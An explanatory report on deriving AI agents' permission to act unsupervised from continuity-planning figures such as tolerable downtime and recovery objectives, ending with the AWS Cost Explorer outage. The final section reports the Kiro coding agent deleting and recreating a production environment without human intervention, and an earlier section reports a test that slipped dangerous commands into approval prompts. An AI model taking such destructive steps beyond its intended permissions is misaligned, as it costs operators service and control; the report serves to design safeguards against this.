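# Using tolerable downtime and data loss to decide how much autonomy an AI agent gets

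## How organisations set limits on downtime and data loss

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in a computing environment, such as editing files, running commands, changing settings or altering databases. An organisation that connects an agent to its systems has to decide which ones the agent may change without asking anyone. An unsupervised action is a change an agent makes without a person's prior approval.

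Continuity planners at many organisations have already estimated, for each system, how long the organisation could manage without it and how much of its data the organisation could tolerate losing. They made these estimates to prepare for fires, failed hardware and cyberattacks, a practice much older than AI agents. The estimates are also relevant to how much autonomy an agent should get, because they give a rough idea of how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency line that breaks can cause a disaster within minutes, while a fault in a system that nobody needs until next week is only a nuisance. Whether a permission rule can be based on these figures depends on what they measure and how people arrive at them.

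### The business impact analysis

The figures come from a business impact analysis, a study of what an organisation loses, hour by hour, when one of its activities or systems stops. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) sets out a procedure for US federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the guide as SP 800-34 Rev. 1, and the guide's catalogue page lists no newer revision. The international counterpart is ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), guidelines that accompany ISO 22301, the standard for business continuity management. ISO 22301 dates from 2019 and was amended in 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of its third edition, also titled *Security and resilience*, closed in May 2026.

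Under the ISO guidelines, the analysis starts with senior managers ranking the organisation's products and services, and the people responsible for the activities behind each one, such as taking orders or paying suppliers, listing those activities. Swanson and colleagues start with a single information system and have the planner find out which processes rely on it. Both methods link a piece of technology to work the organisation does, and analysts measure the loss by its effect on that work.

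Next, the analysts estimate the loss over time. They choose the kinds of harm that matter, such as lost money, legal trouble and a damaged reputation, and can set a threshold at which each becomes unacceptable. Examples in the ISO guidelines include a financial loss large enough to threaten the organisation's viability, a regulator suspending its licence, and a leading news story. The analysts then estimate each harm at set times after the activity stops, such as 1 hour, 6 hours, 24 hours, 3 days and 1 week. Harm almost always grows as an outage goes on, though unevenly, since contract penalties accumulate while damage to a reputation can come all at once. Under the ISO guidelines, analysts also assume that the outage begins at the worst possible moment, such as the end of the financial month, so the resulting limit is stricter than necessary on most days of the year.

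The tolerable downtime is the point at which the organisation reaches the first of its thresholds. Write L_i(t) for the harm of kind *i* after an outage of length *t*, and c_i for the threshold for that kind of harm. Then:

tolerable downtime = the smallest *t* at which L_i(t) ≥ c_i for at least one *i*

For example, managers at a hypothetical wholesaler regard a loss of £100,000 from one outage as unacceptable. They estimate that an outage of the order system would cost the firm £3,000 after one hour, £20,000 after four and £100,000 after ten, when the evening lorries would leave half empty. The system's tolerable downtime is therefore 10 hours, unless the firm would reach a legal or reputational threshold sooner.

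The analysts then list the activity's dependencies, which are all the things it needs to run: people, data, buildings, equipment, computer systems and suppliers. For each dependency, they record how soon the activity needs it and, where it holds information, how much of that information the organisation can tolerate losing. Senior managers approve the results, and the organisation repeats the exercise periodically, often once a year, and after any significant change.

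These figures depend on the judgement of the people who run the activities, and ISO warns that some of them commonly overstate their requirements while others understate them. Overstatement wastes money on fast recovery. Understatement matters more to anyone using the figures to decide how much autonomy an agent gets, because it makes breaking a system look less harmful than it would be. In some cases an outside authority limits the organisation's discretion. Swanson and colleagues cite a federal directive that requires the essential functions of US agencies to have a tolerable downtime of 12 hours or less, and financial regulators have their own rules on how much disruption a bank may accept.

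### The measures on one timeline

Swanson and colleagues call the limit on downtime "maximum tolerable downtime", while ISO calls it "maximum tolerable period of disruption". The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, following ISO 22301, defines ISO's term as the time it would take for a stoppage's adverse impacts to become unacceptable.

The recovery time objective (RTO) is the target time for restoring a system. It has to be shorter than the tolerable downtime, because a system that is running again has not yet caught up. Staff must check it, re-enter whatever the backup lacked and clear the backlog. CMS's *DR Capability Considerations*, from the US agency that runs Medicare, has a separate name for this stage, work recovery time. TechTarget, a trade publication, pictures tolerable downtime as a ceiling with both periods underneath it:

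RTO + work recovery time ≤ tolerable downtime

The ISO guidelines set a weaker condition, that the RTO be no longer than the tolerable downtime. An organisation could meet it by setting the two equal, but would then have no time to redo lost work.

The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most data, measured in time, that an organisation may lose when it restores a system. A firm that backs up every night can lose almost 24 hours of entries if the system fails just before the next backup, so an RPO of one hour requires far more frequent backups. Swanson and colleagues do not count the RPO as part of tolerable downtime, but the two affect each other in practice because a larger gap in the data takes longer to fill by hand.

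Measured recovery time is how long restoring a system took in a drill or a real incident. Suppose the wholesaler has set an RTO of 4 hours and an RPO of 8 hours for its order system, and backs the system up every 8 hours. One day might go like this:

| Time | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The last backup before the failure finishes | |
| 09:00 | The order system fails | Data lost: 7 hours, within the RPO of 8 |
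| 13:00 | Target time for having the system back | RTO: 4 hours |
| 14:30 | The system runs again | Measured recovery time: 5.5 hours |
| 17:00 | Staff finish re-entering the lost orders and those they took on paper | Work recovery time: 2.5 hours |
| 19:00 | The loss would reach £100,000 | Tolerable downtime: 10 hours |

The firm missed its objective by an hour and a half but finished two hours within its limit. If the re-entry had taken five hours, the firm would have exceeded the limit even though the system was back by mid-afternoon.

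### Tolerance, objective and measurement

Tolerable downtime is how long the organisation can go without a system, the recovery time objective (RTO) is how quickly it aims to restore the system, and the measured recovery time is how long restoration has actually taken. People often use one number for all three.

An RTO depends on the organisation's budget as well as its needs. Swanson and colleagues advise planners to set it by weighing the cost of an outage, which rises with its length, against the cost of recovery, which rises with its speed. A mirrored system that can take over at once is expensive, while tape backup is cheap but slow. A short RTO may therefore mean that the organisation cannot do without the system for long, or only that it could afford a quick recovery.

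Setting a recovery objective doesn't show that an organisation can meet it. *Contingency Planning for Information Systems* (Radack, 2010), NIST's summary of the federal guide, recommends testing recovery under conditions as close to normal operation as possible, and testing the recovery procedure for every component. Without such a test or a real outage, an organisation has a target but no measurement of its actual recovery. Cal Poly Pomona's *Acronyms and Definitions* confuses the two in its entry for RTO, which begins with the time in which staff have "demonstrated" recovery during an exercise or an actual event, then continues with the time within which they must recover. The same entry mentions comparing the two figures in a gap analysis, which requires them to be defined separately.

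The RPO has the same problem. Ohio State University's *Business Continuity FAQs* give it two meanings. One is the data loss the business can accept, so if staff can re-enter two days of work by hand, the RPO is 48 hours. The other is the data loss the technical staff expect, so if they back up nightly, the RPO is 24 hours. The expected loss in these examples is smaller than the acceptable loss, but if the numbers were reversed, the organisation would expect to lose more data than it could accept.

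An organisation that mistakes its RTO for the downtime it can tolerate will restrict an agent more than it needs to, because the tolerable downtime is longer. If it mistakes the RTO for its measured recovery time, it will give the agent too much autonomy whenever real recoveries take longer than the RTO.

### Recovery tiers

Most organisations don't want to negotiate separate recovery objectives for hundreds of systems, so they group the systems into recovery tiers. All systems in a tier share the same objectives. The UK Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for courts and prisons, uses five tiers. The figures below come from its *Service Levels for MoJ Applications*, which it last reviewed on 28 May 2026.

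| Level | Effect of an outage | RTO | RPO | Usual means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mission critical | Immediate harm | 0–15 minutes | Zero or near zero | Live duplicates in several regions |
| 2. Business critical | Material disruption to operations | 4–8 hours | 15 minutes to 1 hour | A standby system, ready to take over |
| 3. Operational | Temporary; workarounds exist | Under 24 hours | 4–24 hours | Daily backups |
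| 4. Administrative | Inconvenience | 24–72 hours | 24–48 hours | Ordinary backup and restore |
| 5. Non-critical | Minimal | 72 hours to weeks | 48 hours or more | Repair when staff have time |

The level number gives a recovery time objective (RTO) and a recovery point objective (RPO), but not a tolerable downtime or a measured recovery time. The Ministry of Justice wants teams to document tolerable downtime and work recovery time for their services and to define each service's dependencies, but a person who sees only "Level 4" doesn't have this information.

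The testing requirements make the omission more of a problem. They scale from a full switch to the standby system at Level 1 down to a table-top exercise at Level 5, in which staff talk through the plan without restoring anything. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it means the department will have the fewest measured recovery times for the systems where an outage matters least, which are also the systems where an organisation would most readily let an agent act autonomously. For Level 4, the department also wants periodic reviews in case a system has become more important since it was classified.

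Tier numbers are not comparable between organisations. *DR and Business Criticality Ratings* (Freeman, 2023) describes Brown University's scheme, whose top tier has an RTO of 2 hours and an RPO of 15 minutes. In the British ministry's scheme, that RTO falls between Level 1 (15 minutes) and Level 2 (which starts at 4 hours). Brown's next tier, which includes student and library systems, has an RTO of 24 hours but an RPO of at most 15 minutes, so the university can wait a day for these systems but can lose hardly any of their data. No level in the ministry's scheme fits this combination, because both objectives loosen together from one level to the next. A permission rule based only on downtime would be inadequate for an agent working on Brown's student records system, because the university could tolerate an afternoon's outage but not the permanent loss of an afternoon's entries.

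### How much an agent does alone

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step or let a limited one do simple work by itself. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised all day without being able to change much.

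The scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user. The example for each level uses the same model, tools and request, which is to help explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the division of work between the user and the agent changes.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and asks the agent to help with parts of it. The agent takes only actions that the user has requested or approved. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who divides the tasks with the agent, works in parallel with it and can take over its part at any time. At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take over directly. At Level 4 the user is an *approver*, whom the agent involves only when it gets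 stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential. At Level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

An agent can already act unsupervised at Level 2, where it works on its own share of the tasks, and at Level 5 all its actions are unsupervised. The levels do not correspond exactly to human approval, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent. A change that one agent makes and another approves is still unsupervised if no person has looked at it.

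Recovery figures could be most useful at Level 4, because the user can specify in advance which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably recognise a consequential action without such instructions, and how to stop approvers from losing interest and agreeing to everything. If an organisation used its recovery figures to list the actions that need approval, it would not have to rely on the agent to judge how much an outage matters, and its approvers would have fewer requests to read.

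## A permission rule built from recovery limits

To draw up such a list, an organisation can work out, for each system, whether it could undo an agent's mistake before the harm became unacceptable. An agent may act unsupervised on a system if two conditions hold:

(1) time to notice + time to restore + time to redo work ≤ tolerable downtime

(2) age of the last clean copy when the error occurs + time to notice ≤ recovery point objective (RPO)

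If either condition fails, a person approves each change before it takes effect. Condition (1) limits how long the organisation goes without a properly working system, and condition (2) limits how much data it loses.

A clean copy is a backup made before the error and stored outside the agent's reach. An agent's reach is every system and backup that its credentials and tools let it change, whatever its task. If an agent updates a sales report with a password that also lets it change the order database, the organisation has to check the conditions for both the report and the database.

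The time to restore should be a measured recovery time, not a recovery time objective (RTO). The time to redo work (work recovery time) grows with the amount of data lost, so planners should estimate it for a bad case.

### Why the time to notice appears in both conditions

Continuity plans often leave out the time it takes to notice a problem, because people notice a disruption such as a fire almost immediately. TechTarget's *Understanding security risk management* gives the example of a process with a tolerable downtime of three days, in which staff have one day to restore the systems and two to catch up on the work. That plan uses all three days, so if an agent wrongly overwrote customer records and staff found out a day later, they would finish on the fourth day, after the limit had passed.

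Condition (1) counts downtime from the moment of the error, even if the system keeps running with some wrong records in it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, supports this by noting that users typically can't tell lost data, corrupted data and a long outage apart. After a Gmail incident in 2011 persuaded Google's engineers that four days was a long time for data to be unavailable, they took 24 hours as a starting point for "too long". Counting from the error overstates the harm when most of the system still works, so condition (1) errs towards caution in those cases.

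It counts in condition (2) for a different reason. When a disk fails, the system stops taking new entries, and the organisation loses only what arrived after the last backup. After an agent's error, the system often keeps running, so good entries continue to arrive alongside the damaged ones, and restoring a clean backup discards them all. Suppose a backup finishes at 11:55, an agent corrupts the database at 12:00, and staff notice at 12:30 and close it. When they restore the 11:55 copy, they lose 35 minutes of entries, including those from the 30 minutes after the error. Staff can sometimes recover the later entries from a transaction log if they can separate the good ones from the bad, but the rule assumes that they can't.

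This difference also affects which backups count. Many organisations protect important systems by streaming every change to a replica, a second database that can take over within seconds if the first fails. University of Washington's *Data Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, points out that replication quickly copies corruption too. An organisation with a replica might lose a second of data in a fire, but after an agent's error it would have two corrupted databases and would need an older backup. An RPO of "zero or near zero" that relies on live replicas therefore gives no assurance about data loss from an agent's error.

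Backups also expire. If an organisation keeps its backups for seven days and notices an error eight days after it occurred, it has no clean copy left to restore.

### A worked example

A fictional online shop wants an agent to maintain three of its systems. The sales dashboard shows managers what has sold, the login service checks customers' passwords, and the order database records purchases.

| | Sales dashboard | Login service | Order database |
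|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 8 h | 1 h | 30 min |
| Time to restore | 4 h | 6 h | 1.5 h |
| Time to redo work | 2 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| Total time | 14 h | 8 h | 3 h |
| Tolerable downtime | 72 h | 24 h | 4 h |
| Age of the last clean copy | 12 h | 1 h | 5 min |
| Data lost, including the time to notice | 20 h | 2 h | 35 min |
| RPO | 24 h | 4 h | 15 min |
| May the agent act unsupervised? | Yes | Yes | No |

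The dashboard and the login service meet both conditions if the shop's limits for them already account for all the other systems that depend on them. The order database meets condition (1), since its three hours of downtime would be within the four-hour limit, but it fails condition (2) because the shop would lose 35 minutes of orders and can accept losing only 15.

More frequent backups wouldn't solve this. Even if the shop had copied the database an instant before the error, it would take 30 minutes to notice and would lose 30 minutes of orders. It has to notice faster. Rearranging the two conditions gives the longest that noticing may take:

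longest time to notice = the smaller of (tolerable downtime − time to restore − time to redo work) and (RPO − age of the last clean copy)

This is 10 minutes for the order database, 3 hours for the login service, and 12 hours for the dashboard. Condition (2) sets the limit in all three cases. Ten minutes is too short to wait for a customer to complain, but an automatic check that compares new orders with payments might be fast enough.

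The dashboard's 12 hours are enough on a weekday but too short for a weekend. If the agent makes an error at 6 p.m. on Friday and the first manager notices at 6 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours have passed. Restoring and redoing work takes another 6 hours, which brings the total to 66, within the tolerable downtime of 72. But the clean copy was already 12 hours old on Friday evening, so the shop loses 72 hours of data, which exceeds its RPO of 24. The shop could suspend the agent's permission at weekends or pay for weekend monitoring.

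### Margin and the tier label

The margin is the tolerable downtime minus the total time needed to notice an error, restore the system and redo lost work. The dashboard has a margin of 58 hours, the login service 16 hours and the order database 1 hour.

A larger margin leaves more room for bad estimates. The shop expects to restore the login service in 6 hours, but the work could take 22 without exceeding that service's downtime limit. The order database would exceed its limit if a restore estimated at 1.5 hours took 3.

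A permission rule based only on recovery tiers would block some changes the shop could reverse in time and allow others it might not be able to. Such a rule would let the agent change everything in the lower tiers and nothing in the upper ones, which is quicker than calculating a margin for each system. Suppose the shop's checkout page, which stores no data itself, is in the top tier, with a tolerable downtime of 30 minutes. Monitoring detects a broken page within 2 minutes, and engineers can restore the previous version in another 3. That leaves a margin of 25 minutes, so the agent could update the page unsupervised, although the tier rule would forbid it. The bottom tier includes an archive of old supplier contracts, which the shop could do without for two weeks. The tier rule would let the agent change the archive, but nobody has ever restored it. Without a measured recovery time the shop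 can't calculate a margin, so the margin rule doesn't allow the agent to change the archive unsupervised, at least until someone has timed a restore.

Tier labels also omit information the rule needs. Ohio State University tells staff to base each system's RTO on that system's own ability to recover, excluding the time needed to restore systems it relies on, such as the network or central authentication. A system with a four-hour RTO could therefore take much longer to become usable if the network were also down. The university also lists "No backups" as an RPO choice. A system with that entry has no clean copy to restore, so an agent's error in its data could be permanent.

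A recovery drill supplies the missing measurement, although a drill on one system may not predict how long it takes to restore hundreds. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging such a test on data integrity as well as on the RTO and RPO. If staff restore a database within an hour but find half its records damaged, they still have to deal with the damage, so the full recovery takes longer than the measured time.

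Making errors easier to undo can also widen a margin without changing any limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes giving every tool with reversible effects a named undo action, which an automatic cut-off could trigger without waiting for a support ticket. At the shop, this might cut the time to restore the login service from six hours to a few minutes for the most common mistakes. Other mistakes would still need the full restore.

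### How often the agent would exceed a limit

The two conditions treat each duration as a single known number, when in practice noticing might take ten minutes one week and two days the next. A system can pass on its usual figures and still exceed a limit on a bad day. The organisation can estimate how often that would happen:

breaches per year = actions per year × harmful errors per action × chance that an error exceeds a limit

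If the shop's agent takes 2,000 actions a year on the login service, makes one harmful error per 1,000 actions, and each error has a 5% chance of exceeding a limit, the expected number of breaches is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years. Assuming the errors are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a given year is a little under 10%.

The managers have to decide whether that is acceptable, and their decision holds only for that amount of work. If use of the agent grows to 100,000 actions a year, the same figures give five breaches a year, even though the system's limits and recovery times haven't changed. Errors may also cluster, because an agent that misreads an instruction can apply the same wrong change to thousands of records before anyone notices.

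The error rate is the hardest of these figures to obtain. If the agent completes 2,000 actions in a year without a harmful error, the shop can't conclude that the rate is below one per 1,000, because an agent with a true rate of 1.5 per 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of the same result. A small organisation may need several years of records, or tests on a copy of the system, to get a reliable error rate for the formula.

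Restoring also can't undo an action that takes effect outside the organisation's systems, such as emailing a customer. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude model classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model) from customers' traffic. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. At that rate, 16 of the shop agent's 2,000 actions would be irreversible. The true share could be quite different, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and Anthropic couldn't see whether some of the actions were only simulated. An agent that writes to customers all day would have a far higher share. The shop should require approval for irreversible actions whatever the margin, unless it has an adequate compensating action (one that offsets the effect, such as a refund).

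### When approval is worth its cost

Approval takes a person's time even when the agent has done nothing wrong. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each request, every approval costs the shop $5. Approval pays for itself when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of approval

If one in 1,000 actions causes a harmful error and a reviewer catches half of those errors, the condition becomes 0.001 × 0.5 × loss > $5. Requiring approval is then worth the expense when the average error would cost more than $10,000.

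That average has to include the rare errors that exceed a limit. Suppose an ordinary error in the login service costs the shop $2,000, and one that exceeds a limit costs $100,000. If 5% of errors exceed a limit, the average loss is 0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $100,000 = $6,900, and approval costs more than it saves. If 10% did, the average would be $11,800 and approval would be worthwhile. Doubling the cost of an ordinary error while keeping the chance at 5% would raise the average only to $8,800.

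The calculation is a variant of the standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses, citing work going back to 1977. In that model, an organisation should send an answer for review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. This assumes that review prevents the whole loss, which would put the shop's threshold at $5,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a version for imperfect reviewers. Review is then worthwhile when it lowers the probability of error by more than the cost of review divided by the loss. A reviewer who catches half the errors lowers the shop's error rate from 0.001 to 0.0005, which gives the $10,000 threshold again. The proof also implies that using one threshold for every field in a document is generally not the best choice, since some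 errors cost far more than others. The same reasoning favours a separate decision for each of the shop's systems.

Catching half may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked them for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

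If the shop's reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, approval would be worth its cost only when the average loss exceeded about $37,000. If the reviewer caught 5%, that threshold would rise to $100,000.

Anthropic's automatic check, which it was testing and wanted to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 1,053 commands that the check would have allowed. At those rates, adding a human reviewer to the check would pay off only if the average error cost more than about $880,000. A change approved only by the automatic check still counts as unsupervised.

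These results probably understate what a careful reviewer can do. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and the company running the study had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Claude Code's ordinary users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. A shop that stopped requiring approval for changes to the dashboard might therefore review changes to the order database more carefully.

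The $5 may also be too low. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers as a shared resource and adds the cost of making other tasks wait. A five-minute review delays every task queued behind it, and the delay costs most when a system is already down.

This evidence shows that the rule protects the order database less than it is supposed to. The shop fails condition (2), so it asks a person to approve every change. If the agent attempts two harmful changes a year and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, about 1.7 a year still go through, and each could lose more orders than the shop can accept. The shop would do better to shorten the time to notice a harmful change, or to let the agent draft changes that a database administrator checks and carries out.

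### How published proposals decide autonomy

Several recent schemes limit an agent's autonomy according to how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Their levels and formulas don't include tolerable downtime, RPO or measured recovery time, so they don't specify how quickly an action must be reversed.

Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a training page for engineers, sorts actions by reversibility and "blast radius" (how widely a mistake's effects would spread). An agent may carry out a highly reversible action with a low blast radius alone. It needs approval for a reversible action with a medium blast radius or a hard-to-reverse action with a low one. If an action is hard to reverse and has a medium or high blast radius, the agent may only make suggestions, and a person does the work.

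The table has no row for actions that are easy to reverse but have wide effects, such as an update to the shop's checkout page. Elsewhere, Microsoft requires human approval for every change an agent makes to a production environment, so the shop's agent could not update the checkout page alone, despite the 25-minute margin. Microsoft comes closest to using recovery times when it warns that changes to shared pipeline settings are reversible in theory, but staff may have only seconds between noticing an error and its impact.

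ExxonMobil separates what an agent can do from what it may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it can get. They then lower the permission until they consider the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

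The company has applied this to two working systems. One agent finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but has permission only for A3, where people supervise its work, because an uncontrolled job to fill in missing data could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other agent advises engineers on oil wells. It is capable of C3 but has permission only for A2, where it makes recommendations and people take all the actions, because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well.

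Zheng and colleagues leave the decision about acceptable risk to the company's existing questionnaires. The two conditions could help with that decision for the data agent. Zheng and colleagues describe its repairs as reversible but also warn that a bad repair could silently degrade the data, which would take a long time to notice. The conditions would be of little use for the oil wells, where there is no clean copy to restore. deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, similarly lets agents at one level take reversible or low-risk actions, and requires strong rollback and explicit acceptance of risk before an agent runs high-impact work.

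Other schemes calculate a score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for banks and other financial institutions:

score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact ranges from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible changes such as wire transfers, up to a total of 20. The maximum score is 38, and an agent with 28.5 or more is in the top risk tier, which has the strictest tests. A fully autonomous agent that executes trades, with an impact of 10 and 13 points for its tools, scores 35.2.

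Autonomy is an input to this score, so an institution chooses an agent's autonomy before calculating its risk. It could also work backwards from the tier it wants. To keep the trading agent out of the top tier, it would have to reduce autonomy from 5 to 3, the level at which a person reviews the agent's logs every day. Reversibility has little effect on the final score. Replacing a reversible tool (2.5 points) with an irreversible one (5 points) adds at most 1 point out of 38. Two agents with the same impact, autonomy and tools get the same score even if one institution can undo errors in ten minutes and the other needs three weeks.

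Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, calculate a score for each action instead. Their system, GuardedAct, simulates the repairs that a language model proposes for a faulty online service and estimates the blast radius of each. It then calculates:

rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the proposed repairs) × (1 − reversibility)

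GuardedAct runs a repair automatically if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends the repair to a person. In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, repairs degraded 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when a language model's repairs ran unchecked. GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to a person.

The formula gives some odd results when an organisation uses it as a general permission rule. Reversing a configuration change has a reversibility of 0.9, so it always scores at least 0.9 and passes, however many services it might disrupt. Restarting a service has a reversibility of 0.1. A restart with a blast radius of 4 scores 0.64 and passes if another proposed repair has a blast radius of 10. If the restart is the only proposal, it scores 0.1 and fails, although it would do the same harm. Comparing the restart's consequences with a fixed limit, such as the service's tolerable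 downtime, would avoid this inconsistency. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) also scores each action, by adding weighted terms that include blast radius, and requires several people to sign off high-scoring changes such as new firewall rules.

The proposal closest to this rule comes from Commvault, which sells backup and recovery software. Pranay Ahlawat, Commvault's chief technology and AI officer, and Rob Lawrence, a strategist at its partner Microsoft, wrote the company's August 2026 white paper, *The Ceiling on AI Autonomy Isn't Intelligence. It's Recovery*. They argue that an organisation's ability to recover sets the limit on autonomy, because controls will fail to stop some wrong actions and no organisation will let a workflow run unattended if it can't reconstruct what the agent did and reverse it.

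The argument is sound but limited, and it also favours the company's products. Ahlawat and Lawrence give no recovery times or thresholds, so a manager could not use their argument to decide whether a six-hour restore was fast enough. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run online services, reaches a similar position and is more specific about evidence. It recommends granting authority according to verified recovery and side effects, and warns that a command can report success when the service has not recovered. An organisation that followed this advice would have the measured recovery times that condition (1) needs, but would still have to compare them with a limit.

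### Recovery objectives for the agent itself

Some guidance gives recovery times for agents, but these specify how soon a firm needs an agent back after it stops working, not how much autonomy to give it. *Business Continuity and Disaster Recovery* (2026), written for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, sorts agents into four tiers. A trading assistant belongs to Tier 1, with an RTO under 1 hour and an RPO under 15 minutes. A personal productivity agent belongs to Tier 4, with an RTO under 72 hours and an RPO under 24 hours.

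An agent's own recovery limits don't show what it may change. A personal assistant that its owner could easily do without for three days might hold a password to the payments database, where it could cause an unacceptable loss in minutes. The rule therefore uses the database's limits, rather than the assistant's "Tier 4" rating, to decide whether the assistant can work unsupervised.

AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* likewise applies recovery time objectives (RTOs) to an agent's own failures, which should trigger automatic cut-offs and fallbacks. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) applies RTOs and recovery point objectives (RPOs) to the ledger that records which agent actions an organisation has authorised. Work can queue while the ledger is unavailable, so its RTO depends on the business. Its RPO is effectively zero because losing a record could leave the organisation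 unsure what it had approved.

An agent's own recovery features can still shorten the time to restore the systems it changes. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 50 harnesses and runtimes, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it. Of the 38 in practical use rather than research, 34 had some form of rollback, but the reports showed only 15 exercising it. Two had some form of compensating action, and neither had exercised it. An organisation should test an agent's undo feature on its own systems before using a shorter time to restore in condition (1).

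The rule assumes that the organisation knows every system the agent can change and everything that relies on those systems. It also assumes that the organisation has a clean copy to restore from and a realistic estimate of how long restoring will take, notices errors as quickly as it expects, and faces no serious harm besides downtime and lost data. Incidents since 2022 have tested each of these assumptions.

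## Amazon: an outage in a cost-reporting service and stricter review for 335 systems

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. An engineer had been using Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon develops and sells. The loss was small and the agent apparently worked unsupervised, so the outage shows how the rule applies to a system that matters little. Amazon and the Financial Times, which first reported the story in February 2026, disagree about whether the agent was at fault.

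### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers allowed Kiro to make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, according to GeekWire. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outcome "small but entirely foreseeable".

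According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required before making changes.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). The company describes the interruption as brief, without giving its length, and says it affected one service in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer inquired about the interruption. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader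 permissions than expected" and that Kiro, by default, requests authorisation before taking any action.

Amazon also disputes where a second outage happened. Several employees linked the outage to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

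The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. In both, an engineer with broad permissions used an agent that could act with them. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but a person might not have chosen to. The company also told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its statements include no error rates to check this against. Amazon has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells these tools, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

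It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion itself. If Kiro asked first and the engineer agreed, the deletion was supervised, but the senior employee's comment suggests that nobody intervened.

### Whether the rule would have allowed the deletion

A planner would need Cost Explorer's limits on downtime and data loss to apply the rule's two conditions. Neither these limits nor the service's recovery tier is public, so any answer is an inference.

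Customers can probably tolerate a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer, because they use it to study spending over weeks or months and most of them can wait a day to look at a chart. If the tolerable downtime were 24 hours, the margin would be 11 hours, assuming that AWS had little work to redo afterwards. If it were 8 hours, the outage would have exceeded it by 5 hours.

The data condition is harder to judge. AWS needs usage records to bill its customers, and if it keeps those records outside Cost Explorer, it could rebuild the reports from them. Neither Amazon nor the press accounts mention any lost data. The simple rule would therefore probably have allowed the deletion, and the reported loss was small enough to justify that. Microsoft's stricter guidance would have required a person's approval.

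Amazon received no inquiries, which weakly supports this. Some customers may have noticed the fault and waited. The outage also came mid-month, when fewer finance departments are closing their accounts, but under the ISO guidelines, analysts should assume an outage comes at the worst possible moment. A customer whose computing bill was rising out of control that day would have needed the service much sooner than most.

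AWS also didn't know in advance that recovery would take 13 hours. Unless it had already rebuilt this environment in a drill or a real incident, it had no measured recovery time and, under a strict application of the rule, would have had to refuse permission. Since December, it has had a measurement it could use.

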